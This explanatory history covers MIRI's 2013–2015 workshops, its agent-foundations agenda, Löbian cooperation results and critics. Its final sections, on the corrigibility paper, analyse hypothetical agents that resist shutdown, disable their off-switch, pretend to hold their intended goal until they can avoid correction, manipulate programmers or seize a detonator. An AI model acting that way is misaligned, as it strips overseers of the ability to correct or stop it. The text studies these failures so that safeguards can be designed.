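# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 2013 to 2015

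## The change of name and the research workshops

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make very capable artificial intelligence safe. Until January 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute, after the singularity, a popular term for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence. It was founded in 2000 and for its first four years consisted only of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. He had in mind superintelligent systems, which would be much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. By 2006, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute was doing more outreach than research. It held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and ran training in rationality. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences,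 a long series of essays on clear thinking, and later a Harry Potter novel with much the same aim.

In mid-2012 Singularity University, a training organisation in Silicon Valley, offered to buy the Summit, and the deal closed that December. The outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* makes clear that the institute would otherwise have kept running the conference. Because people could confuse two organisations with "Singularity" in their names, the institute agreed to stop using the word. When MIRI announced its new name, it said it had chosen a general one because researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or partisan. The rationality training went to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, leaving the institute with research.

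Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, spent much of early 2013 working out what kind of research MIRI should do. In April, MIRI (2013) published a strategy that cut back outreach and put mathematics first. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to spread the same message with a prestige that MIRI could not match. It was hard to hire people for research on strategy, meaning how AI will develop and what might help, because few could do it well. That research also rested on assumptions that many academics do not share. The philosophical problems, such as working out what humanity would want on reflection, were still too confused to state precisely. But a mathematician can get interested in a well-defined mathematical problem without believing anything in particular about the future of AI. As evidence, MIRI mentioned that Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, had commented on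 one of its draft results within hours. This is weak evidence, because someone who comments on a draft may not go on to work on the next problem.

### The workshops

MIRI had limited money for salaries and did not yet know how best to produce this kind of mathematics, so it invited people for about a week at a time. It estimated that a small workshop cost about $5,000 and treated each one as a cheap experiment to run before hiring anybody. The workshops were meant to find researchers worth employing, introduce the problems to new people, and make progress on them. Each workshop in 2013 opened with a day or two of tutorials.

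The workshops were modelled on a trial held from 11 to 18 November 2012, which MIRI's *March Newsletter* describes. Four people took part: Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz of Google, and Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, who supplied the central idea. Their result became the paper *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that no consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can define which of its own sentences are true. The four found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called a "loophole". If each sentence is given a probability instead of being labelled true or false, the language can describe its own probabilities to within an arbitrarily small error. Their proof shows that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists but gives no way to compute it.

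Five workshops followed in 2013.

| Month | Length | Participants | Subject | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3 weeks | 12 | As many open problems as possible | Progress on definability of truth, robust cooperation and the Löbian obstacle |
| July | 1 week | 8 | Logical omniscience, self-reflective agents | One main result, in a blog post by Abram Demski |
| September | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory | Extensions of robust cooperation, new toy problems |
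| November (Oxford) | 1 week | 11 | Same as July | Theory that fed into the December workshop |
| December | 1 week | 13 | Same as July | 7 technical reports |

Logical omniscience is the unrealistic assumption, built into standard probability theory, that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows. The Löbian obstacle is the difficulty a formal reasoner has in trusting a successor that uses the same axioms.

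MIRI kept the April workshop broad to learn quickly which problems it could make progress on and which people were good at them. Only five of the twelve participants could stay for all three weeks. The later workshops were shorter and mostly narrower. By MIRI's own account, the July workshop made less progress per day than the April one. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford hosted the November workshop.

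Thirty-five researchers attended at least one of the five workshops, and seven more people came for a first day only. Fifteen of the 35 had a PhD, nine of them in mathematics and four in computer science. Three held faculty posts at assistant professor level or above. Most of the rest were graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers. MIRI opened applications in June and had received 227 serious ones by the end of the year. With 47 still to process, it had judged 60 applicants promising, and 23 of those 60 attended a workshop that year. About half of the 23 had had little or no contact with MIRI before. Nate Soares got in by another route, working through several textbooks from a reading list on MIRI's website until he knew enough mathematics to take part.

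At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Muehlhauser defended this ratio by arguing that people who can run an organisation are easier to find than people who can do this research, so it made sense to hire enough of them that researchers would not have to write grant proposals or plan events. The 2013 workshops succeeded as a way to recruit researchers, as two participants, Soares and Benja Fallenstein, joined as research fellows in April 2014.

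MIRI held only one workshop in 2014 because, according to its review of that year, the staff needed time to write up existing results and to recruit. MIRI also started MIRIx, a programme of local groups that study its research problems. By early 2015 there were 14 active groups, and about 85 people had been to at least one meeting. The number of technical papers and reports rose from 10 in 2013 to 14 in 2014. The real increase was larger, since seven of those from 2013 were the unusually short reports of the December workshop.

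### Robust cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

One result of the April workshop concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, once and separately, to cooperate or defect. In one version, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other player does. The textbook conclusion is that two rational players defect and get 1 point each, although both could have had 2.

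*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version of the game in which the players are computer programs and each receives the other's source code before it moves. Economists and computer scientists had already found one program that does well in this version, CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code exactly matches its own. No opponent can exploit CliqueBot, but it also defects against a CliqueBot written in another programming language. Simulating the opponent is no better, because two programs that each simulate the other never finish.

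The workshop's programs instead search for a proof about the opponent's move, using Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about that move because numbers can encode programs, sentences and proofs.

This works because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any sentence φ, □φ means "PA has a proof of φ", so the formula □φ → φ states that if φ is provable, it is true. Löb showed that PA proves this formula only when it also proves φ itself. If φ is the falsehood 0 = 1, the formula amounts to the statement that PA is consistent. So if PA could prove its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1. As Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety*, this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

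The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which in PA is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". If ψ has a proof, then PA can also prove that ψ has a proof, and from the two together it proves φ. PA can formalise this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Combined with the theorem's assumption, □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ. That is equivalent to ψ, so PA has proved ψ. It can therefore prove □ψ as well, and φ follows.

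FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it is natural to guess that neither will find a proof and both will defect, since each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists how a version of this game would turn out, and all of them got it wrong at first.

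The two FairBots cooperate. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. The second FairBot's code makes it cooperate whenever PA has a proof of A. PA can verify this from the code, so PA proves □A → B. In the same way PA proves □B → A.
2. It follows in PA that if A and B both have proofs, then A and B are both true.
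3. Any proof of the combined sentence "A and B" yields a proof of each half. So PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, with "A and B" as φ. PA therefore proves "A and B".
5. Since PA has the proof, both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev had found the argument earlier, in an unpublished draft that Barasz and colleagues credit. The argument does not depend on the two programs being copies, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, as do FairBots that search for proofs from somewhat different sets of axioms.

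Whether programs cooperate can depend on which action requires a proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study CupodBot, a mirror image of FairBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. They prove that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout two programs also swaps the outcomes. Two CupodBots with a large enough search budget therefore defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds friendlier than FairBot. When versions of CupodBot and FairBot that search only up to a fixed proof length meet, CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects.

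FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so earns 2 points when it could have earned 3 by defecting. PrudentBot avoids this with an extra test. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent.

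CooperateBot fails the extra test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3 points. FairBot passes. It would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA proved that DefectBot cooperates, but PA proves the opposite, so a consistent PA has no such proof. The test needs the stronger system because PA cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot and FairBot then each depend on a proof that the other cooperates, as two FairBots do, and Löb's theorem again shows that both cooperate. Two PrudentBots also cooperate.

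Barasz and colleagues consider programs that decide purely on what they can prove about the opponent's behaviour. If such a program looks only at how the opponent treats the program itself, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with CooperateBot, because both opponents provably cooperate with it and it cannot distinguish them. A program of this kind therefore needs some test involving a third program if it is to cooperate provably with FairBot but not with CooperateBot.

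The paper uses a joke about the common cold to defend exploiting CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. A cold virus could mutate and put you in hospital, and it almost never does, but nobody feels obliged to return the favour by infecting friends. PrudentBot is not the best possible program, because one can always write an opponent that punishes it. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot does well against it and PrudentBot does badly. The paper also acknowledges that perfectly reliable exchange of source code is an artificial assumption, and that its theorems show this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical for real agents.

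A more basic limit was that the original FairBot defects only when no proof of any length exists, which no computer can establish by searching. Barasz and colleagues asserted that versions with a length limit would behave in the same way. In 2016 Critch, by then at MIRI, proved this for a FairBot that searches proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. One possible problem was that the proof of cooperation would always be slightly too long for the search. Critch avoided this by proving cooperation for all sufficiently large k at once. That general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds roughly as many characters as it takes to write k down. Because that number grows only with the logarithm of k, the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

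Critch extended the result to any two programs that follow the same principle of fairness, if their search limits grow fast enough with the length of the opponent's code. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the self-cooperation result in the proof assistant Lean. How large k has to be is still an open problem, according to Levine. A search through every proof up to a large k is finite but too slow to be practical.

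Recent experiments have language models read the opponent's strategy instead of using proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that the best of twelve models could tell from the code, in 88% of cases, whether a strategy would keep cooperating with a cooperator. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, had a model judge strategies written in ordinary English. The winner among nine was similar to FairBot in that it shared with exactly those players that would share with it.

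### The director's assessment

Muehlhauser judged that MIRI had produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all the years from 2000 to 2012. MIRI's list for those thirteen years is short, with a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. But Muehlhauser thought that, including unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress before 2013 than the whole institute made in 2013.

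The workshops had introduced many new researchers to the problems, but they led to less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped. He considered the participants very bright, but almost all were under 30 and had few publications. More experienced people would have known more of the related results and more about getting a paper through peer review.

Muehlhauser's experience also weakened part of the case for mathematics. He could find earlier academic work related to every open problem that Yudkowsky had described, so the problems could be presented as ordinary questions in logic or computer science. But the people who contributed most thought of them as Friendly AI problems, while others could work all day on closely related questions that had no discernible value for Friendly AI. If he was right, a mathematician with no interest in AI was much less useful to MIRI than it had assumed in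 its April strategy.

The researchers Muehlhauser most wanted as collaborators complained most often that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or that MIRI had not explained it clearly enough for them to follow without more effort than they were willing to spend. He had long thought that writing style mattered, and his experience that year confirmed it for him.

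## The technical research agenda

In December 2014 MIRI published *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a survey of the problems it wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to work on. In the paper, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they name three challenges in building one. The agent must reliably pursue whatever goals it is given. It must help its programmers correct the mistakes that its first version will inevitably contain. And since nobody can write down everything people care about, it must learn what to value. The agenda divides these challenges into six topics.

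| Challenge | Topic | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents | Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? |
| Reliable agents | Decision theory | What would have happened if the agent had acted differently? |
| Reliable agents | Logical uncertainty | How likely is a mathematical claim that the agent has no time to check? |
| Reliable agents | Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor smarter than itself? |
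| Tolerance of error | Corrigibility | What would make an agent accept correction? |
| Learning what to value | Value learning | How can an agent find out what people want? |

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* lists six supporting papers, one for each topic. In 2016 MIRI retitled the overview *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from a second agenda it was starting on machine learning. Agent foundations is the study of what it means for an agent to reason and decide well when it is part of the world it reasons about.

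Value learning got the least attention at MIRI in these years. If programmers label many scenes of happy people as good and many scenes of suffering people as bad, the simplest rule that fits the labels may be that human-shaped things with happy faces are good. An agent that follows this rule could fill the world with smiling puppets. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that notices what its training data leave open and asks about it. Greater intelligence would not solve the problem by itself, because a system could understand what its programmers intended without acting on it, just as people use contraception even though they understand that natural selection made sex pleasant for the sake of reproduction.

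### Why theory should come first

Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing could make a superintelligent system trustworthy. They cited a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used tracks on the circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would never have found this solution in a simulation that contained only the parts the experimenters thought relevant. A superintelligent system would find stranger solutions, so its makers should know why it will behave well in situations they never tested. They need an exact statement of the problem the system solves and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but work on the statement can start before then.

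Soares and Fallenstein's main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle. It would list every possible move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, and then work backwards to find the moves that lead to a win. No computer can search the whole tree of moves, so practical programs search part of it and estimate the rest, and their programmers know what the estimate approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of how a machine could, in principle, achieve general intelligence.

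The comparison supports only part of their case. Chess has fixed rules and an exact definition of winning, and general intelligence may have no ideal of that kind. A programmer can also learn from Shannon's tree what a shortcut is for, but not how far to trust it. Programmers mostly find that out by letting the program play, the kind of testing that Soares and Fallenstein considered insufficient for superintelligence. They expected that poorly understood methods might well be enough to build powerful AI without the theory, but thought it unlikely that anyone could then align it.

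MIRI's researchers chose topics by four criteria. A topic had to be tractable, with concrete problems that people could make progress on immediately. It had to be uncrowded, which ruled out program verification, a crucial subject that already had an active research community. It had to focus on alignment more than on AI in general. Finally, it had to be unsafe to delegate to machines. A capable AI system could do the engineering work of improving computer vision, but it would be unsafe to have a system with an incentive to deceive its programmers design the solution to deception.

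The topics meet the third criterion least clearly. Soares and Fallenstein concede that better theories of decision and of logical uncertainty might help people build any intelligent system, but they argue that these theories would help more with aligned systems, since unaligned ones may not need them.

### Agents inside the world

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) describes Solomonoff induction, which dates from 1964, as the closest thing to a definition of ideal learning. Solomonoff induction predicts a stream of bits by considering every environment that a computer program could produce and giving simpler programs more weight. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds actions and rewards. Both are separate from the environment they learn about. Because neither is computable, neither can appear among its own hypotheses or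 model a world that contains an equally powerful reasoner. MIRI called the problem of learning from inside the world naturalized induction.

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano solved part of this problem with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it. A program could try to create a paradox by asking whether it will probably output 1 and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later used reflective oracles to solve an old problem in game theory. The problem was to find a broad class of players who can learn about each other because each one's hypotheses include the other's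 real strategy.

Decision theory also has trouble with agents that are part of the world. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Both run the same deterministic program, so they must make the same move, and both do better if that move is to cooperate. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its physical effects. The agent cannot affect its copy, so the theory treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends defecting, for the same reason as in the ordinary game. Some philosophers accept this result, but Soares and Fallenstein consider it a mistake.

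Finding a replacement for causal reasoning is hard. The agent needs to know what would follow if its program produced a different output, but the program has only one possible output, so supposing another is like supposing that 7 is even. It is also unclear what counts as a copy. The opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or match the agent's move only 98% of the time. FairBot, the program from the 2013 workshop that cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will, handles some of these cases without providing a general answer. In 2015 Scott Garrabrant conjectured a link between the length of proofs and what would follow from a different output. Sam Eisenstat disproved the conjecture and then its revised version.

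### Logical uncertainty

A ball dropped into a box containing an elaborate Rube Goldberg machine can come out through one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory deals well with uncertainty about which machine is in the box. But once you know the machine's full design, the ball's exit follows logically, and the theory requires you to be certain of it even if the machine is too complicated to trace. Nearly all real reasoning about plans and software involves this uncertainty about what follows from known facts.

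A good theory must at least assign probabilities that respect known logical relations and follow observed patterns. The first requirement means that if a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of the two outputs should add up to at most 1. The second means that someone who has seen many digits of pi should consider 8 and 3 equally likely to be some distant digit, even without a proof that they are equally common.

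Peano arithmetic (PA) has infinitely many axioms of induction. A method that treats these axioms as independent, like coin tosses, gives probability zero to all of them being true together, so it cannot take arithmetic as its starting point. Soares (2016) points out in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that an earlier proposal by Abram Demski had this fault.

By early 2016 MIRI had one algorithm for each demand, but the two seemed incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues, which presents a single method that meets both demands. The method treats probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profit at limited risk.

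### Vingean reflection and the Löbian obstacle

The people who built Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. But they understood how it searched for moves, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and would do so effectively. The article *Vingean reflection* uses this example to show that trusting a system does not require predicting its actions. An AI that builds a smarter successor is in the same position. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that if the AI could work out everything its successor would do, it would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI named this observation after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

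MIRI studied the problem using agents that act only on formal proofs. It did not expect real AI to work this way, but people use formal verification where they need very high confidence, as in autopilot software. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which build similar ones in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles.

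Suppose a parent and its successor both reason from axioms T, which include Peano arithmetic. The successor takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The parent builds the successor only if it can prove in T that everything the successor does will be safe.

1. The parent can read the successor's design. It proves that if the successor takes an action, then T has a proof that the action is safe.
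2. To conclude that the action really is safe, the parent also needs the step from "T proves it" to "it is true". It cannot know in advance which proofs the successor will find. If it is to trust them all, it needs □φ → φ for every sentence φ, where □φ now means "T has a proof of φ".
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only if it already proves φ. So T would have to prove every sentence, including 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

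This is the Löbian obstacle. Trusting only the successor's conclusions about safety does not help, because T would then prove that every action is safe and the parent's test would approve everything. The problem does not depend on the successor being smarter, since the parent cannot approve even an exact copy of itself in this way.

One way out is to give the parent an extra axiom stating that everything the successor's axioms prove is true. The successor must then do without that axiom, and whatever it builds must be weaker still. An agent that starts with a hundred such axioms can have only a hundred generations of trusted descendants. Some weaker kinds of trust have no such limit, but *A simple model of the Löbstacle* warns that they can lead to endless procrastination, in which each agent leaves a task to a successor it trusts to do it and the task never gets done. Fallenstein and Soares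 (2014) showed in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that an agent can justify minor changes to itself under certain assumptions about the outside world.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) went further than the other results of the period. Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic, and assumed the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove it exists. They used this assumption to build a model of the logic inside the logic itself. Every provable sentence is true in this model, and they ensured that it means the same thing outside the model. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the assumption goes beyond the axioms of the logic they reason about. They also obtained an endless chain of reasoners in which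 each trusts the next, by assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and requiring that no reasoner can put off a task forever.

An outside reviewer noted that the researchers had not tried the method on an actual self-modifying program and seemed not to have built a working checker for proofs represented inside the logic. Soares agreed. The follow-up project, which the Future of Life Institute helped fund, went slowly because HOL itself needed more development.

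### MIRI's score for 2015

Malo Bourgon (2016), by then MIRI's chief operating officer, compared the year's progress with what MIRI had expected.

| Area | Expected | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Modest | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest |
| Vingean reflection | Modest | Modest |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Limited | Limited |

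The good result in the first row is based on reflective oracles and the two algorithms for logical uncertainty. On error tolerance, Bourgon wrote that corrigibility might be less tractable than MIRI had thought, or might have to wait for progress elsewhere. Soares gave the scores, and outsiders could not check them because he had not published his expectations beforehand.

### Critics and replies

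The most basic objection is that real AI will not have these problems. Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford graduate student in computer science, raised it when he met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in October 2013. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, also took part. According to MIRI's summary (2014), Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logical ones were unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky answered that safety needs lawful probabilistic reasoning and a transparent utility function. He said that watching a system behave well and applying statistics to its past behaviour would not be enough.

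Three years later, reviewers for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, developed the objection further in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One reviewer expected AI to reason by rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helps. Another thought that an agent could trust itself as people do, from evidence of how reliable it has been. Soares largely agreed with the second point and said that MIRI wanted to turn this intuition into mathematics. He replied to the first that a rule of thumb works badly if the ideal it approximates does not work.

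A third reviewer objected to theorems about what a reasoner does given unlimited time. A method can satisfy such a theorem and still assign certainty to a false claim today, as long as more computing would correct the error. Safety also doesn't require finding every pattern, provided the method's uncertainty is well calibrated. This reviewer preferred work on the flaws of existing learning algorithms, such as their tendency to overestimate how good a situation is. Soares considered that work worthwhile but thought that machine-learning researchers would do it anyway. That division of labour is reasonable, but it does not address the reviewer's concern about whether a method is safe at a given moment.

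Some early readers of the agenda argued that theory and working systems have to develop together. Engineers knew the laws of physics long before they could build long bridges or aircraft, and they needed experiments to deal with complications in materials and airflow. One of these readers thought the brain, the only known general intelligence, looked like a collection of learned tricks with no ideal method behind it. Soares agreed that practical work was necessary, but thought the AI systems of 2014 were too far from general intelligence for researchers to learn much about its safety from them. He also asked how anyone would build a reliable agent with unlimited computing power, a problem nobody could solve even though it is easier than building one on a real computer.

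Karnofsky preferred to leave many of the hardest problems until better AI tools could help with them. Yudkowsky feared that there would be too little time by then, and that an AI able to help so much might not be safe. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a system that only answers questions was fairly plausible and its internal state not too hard to examine, while Yudkowsky thought such a system would be very hard to build and expected its workings to be opaque at first. Chatbots have since shown that question-answering systems are feasible, but their makers still understand only part of what happens inside them.

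Critics also questioned the quality of the research. Open Philanthropy had asked twelve people, eight of them from outside, to assess three MIRI papers. One wrote that a paper on logical uncertainty added "very little to what is already known", and another found gaps in its main proof, which Taylor then filled. Soares conceded that neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty was compelling alone, but he thought their value lay in the conflict between their methods, which had led to *Logical Induction*.

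Open Philanthropy nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, without fully endorsing its work. Gregory Lewis, commenting on MIRI's fundraising appeal, found the review damning and pointed out that the reasons for the grant had little to do with the research. He lost a $1,000 bet with Carl Shulman that the next review would be no more favourable.

Daniel Dewey, who had spent over 100 hours on the evaluation for Open Philanthropy, published his own assessment in 2017. He doubted that the theory would apply to advanced AI as people would build it, and thought it more promising to have systems learn from humans how to reason. He also asked which concrete failures the research would prevent. Soares, in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, said that MIRI could foresee such failures and that they had some bearing on its choice of problems. He had earlier attributed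 much of the disagreement with Open Philanthropy to mathematical intuitions that neither side could state precisely. If so, a sympathetic expert could study the agenda for weeks and still not be persuaded, which is a serious weakness in a programme meant to attract other researchers.

### What became of the agenda

In 2016 MIRI began to spend about half its research effort on a machine learning agenda led by Taylor. Most of the work on error tolerance and value learning moved to this agenda, whose premise was that advanced AI would resemble the learning systems of the day. MIRI also gave Vingean reflection a lower priority because there had been no major theoretical breakthrough since an idea of Fallenstein's from late 2012 (MIRI 2016). Soares had set a very ambitious goal for the original agenda, which was to develop a version of AIXI that is fully part of its world, but no such theory appeared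 by his target date of 2020.

Soares had hoped that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first, but it did not. Today's strongest AI systems are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data, and their makers built them without the theory that Soares and Fallenstein wanted developed first. The two had already doubted that the theory was necessary for capability, and these systems show that it was not. They leave open whether anyone can make such systems safe when they are much smarter than people.

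In 2023 MIRI adopted a new strategy with policy as its first objective. When Soares handed leadership to Bourgon that year, he wrote that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths, but that growing public awareness of AI had opened new political possibilities. MIRI also hired a manager to lead its efforts to explain the dangers to the public. It kept some technical research, with separate budgets for Yudkowsky, Soares and Bourgon because they disagreed about which directions were promising.

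Work on agents that trust their successors continues on a small scale. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of working notes, extends a result from 2025 to agents that are partly wrong about their own future choices. The error carries over into the result without growing, but the agent can fully approve its successors only if the error falls to zero as the agent learns.

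Language models have also given computer scientists a new reason to study self-modifying programs. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that such a program should provide a proof for every change it makes to itself, which is close to the design MIRI started from. If people trust the proof checker and never let the program alter it, the program does not have to prove that its own logic is sound. The Löbian obstacle returns if the program has to justify replacing the checker with another that uses the same axioms.

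## The corrigibility paper and the shutdown problem

The agenda's topic of error tolerance, on which MIRI made only limited progress in 2015, grew out of a paper that Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky wrote with Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. *Corrigibility* (2015) asks how to build a powerful AI system that has no incentive to resist its makers when they try to correct it. MIRI released the paper in October 2014 and, in the announcement *New paper*, called corrigibility a new problem area in Friendly AI research. Soares presented it in January 2015 at a workshop in Austin, Texas, during the yearly conference of AAAI, an association of AI researchers.

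### Why an agent would resist correction

Programmers can stop an ordinary program and rewrite it. A system as intelligent as a person might foresee this and prevent it, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Soares and colleagues considered agents that maximise expected utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest number on average. *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment, uses the example of an agent that makes paperclips. Such an agent expects fewer paperclips if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to disable the switch and to stop anyone from changing its goal.

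Telling the agent that it has the wrong goal doesn't help. If it maximises U and learns that its programmers meant to give it U*, it still judges a switch to U* by U, and so rates the switch as bad. Its best plan may be to act as though it had U* until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. At a minimum, such an agent

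1. tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
2. does not manipulate or deceive them;
3. tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault;
4. preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Subtracting points for deception or for blocking the button is not a reliable way to get this behaviour, because an agent that expects its programmers to replace U would still gain by making them believe that it already had the right goal. The penalty only gives the agent a reason to look for a way of influencing them that falls outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues thought it a mistake to build a machine that runs such a search, even if the search is likely to fail. They compared the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster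 because the heating coil burns the bread.

"Corrigibility" also argues that leaving the agent uncertain about its values is not enough. Suppose the agent must learn what gives people inner satisfaction and maximise it. The programmers expect to stop any alarming behaviour by telling the agent that they are dissatisfied. But the agent may work out which drugs satisfy people most, and then resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging them. It can learn what its goal requires it to learn, but it has no reason to accept that the programmers described the goal wrongly.

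### Two utility functions and a button

To make the problem precise, Soares and colleagues represented correction in its crudest form, as a button that tells the agent to shut down. They didn't expect anyone to attach such a button to a real system, and used it only to study the incentives. In their model, the agent takes an action, a₁, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes another action, a₂, which may be to shut down.

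The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which they do not fully trust, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine them into a single function U that meets five conditions:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to cause a press.
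4. U gives it an incentive to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The simplest way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N if the button stays unpressed and U_S if somebody presses it. The agent then shuts down when told to, but beforehand it tries to cause or prevent the press, depending on which case it expects to score higher.

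| Action | Value if unpressed | Chance of a press | Expected utility if shutdown is worth 0 | If worth 10 | If worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Hinder the press | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Cause the press | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

If shutdown is worth 0, hindering the button press has an expected utility of 8.1, compared with 5 for the default action. The agent therefore gives up a point of normal utility to make shutdown less likely. If shutdown is worth 20, causing the press has an expected utility of 18.9, compared with 15 for the default. This can be dangerous because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do something terrible so that its programmers press it.

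With a shutdown value of 10, the agent chooses the default action. Any value between 7.75 and 10.25 would work for these actions, but the range shrinks towards 10 as the agent loses less by manipulating. The right value also changes with the agent's prospects. If the agent wins the lottery, it expects more from staying switched on and so gains a reason to avoid shutdown. If it suffers a heavy loss, it would prefer to be shut down.

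### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010) had already worked on a remedy in *Utility indifference*, which describes a guard who is ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator or the guard before misbehaving, but it would have no reason to do so if it did not care whether the explosives went off. Armstrong proposed adjusting the AI's utility function so that it expects the same utility from both outcomes of a chance event, and then letting that event set off the explosives.

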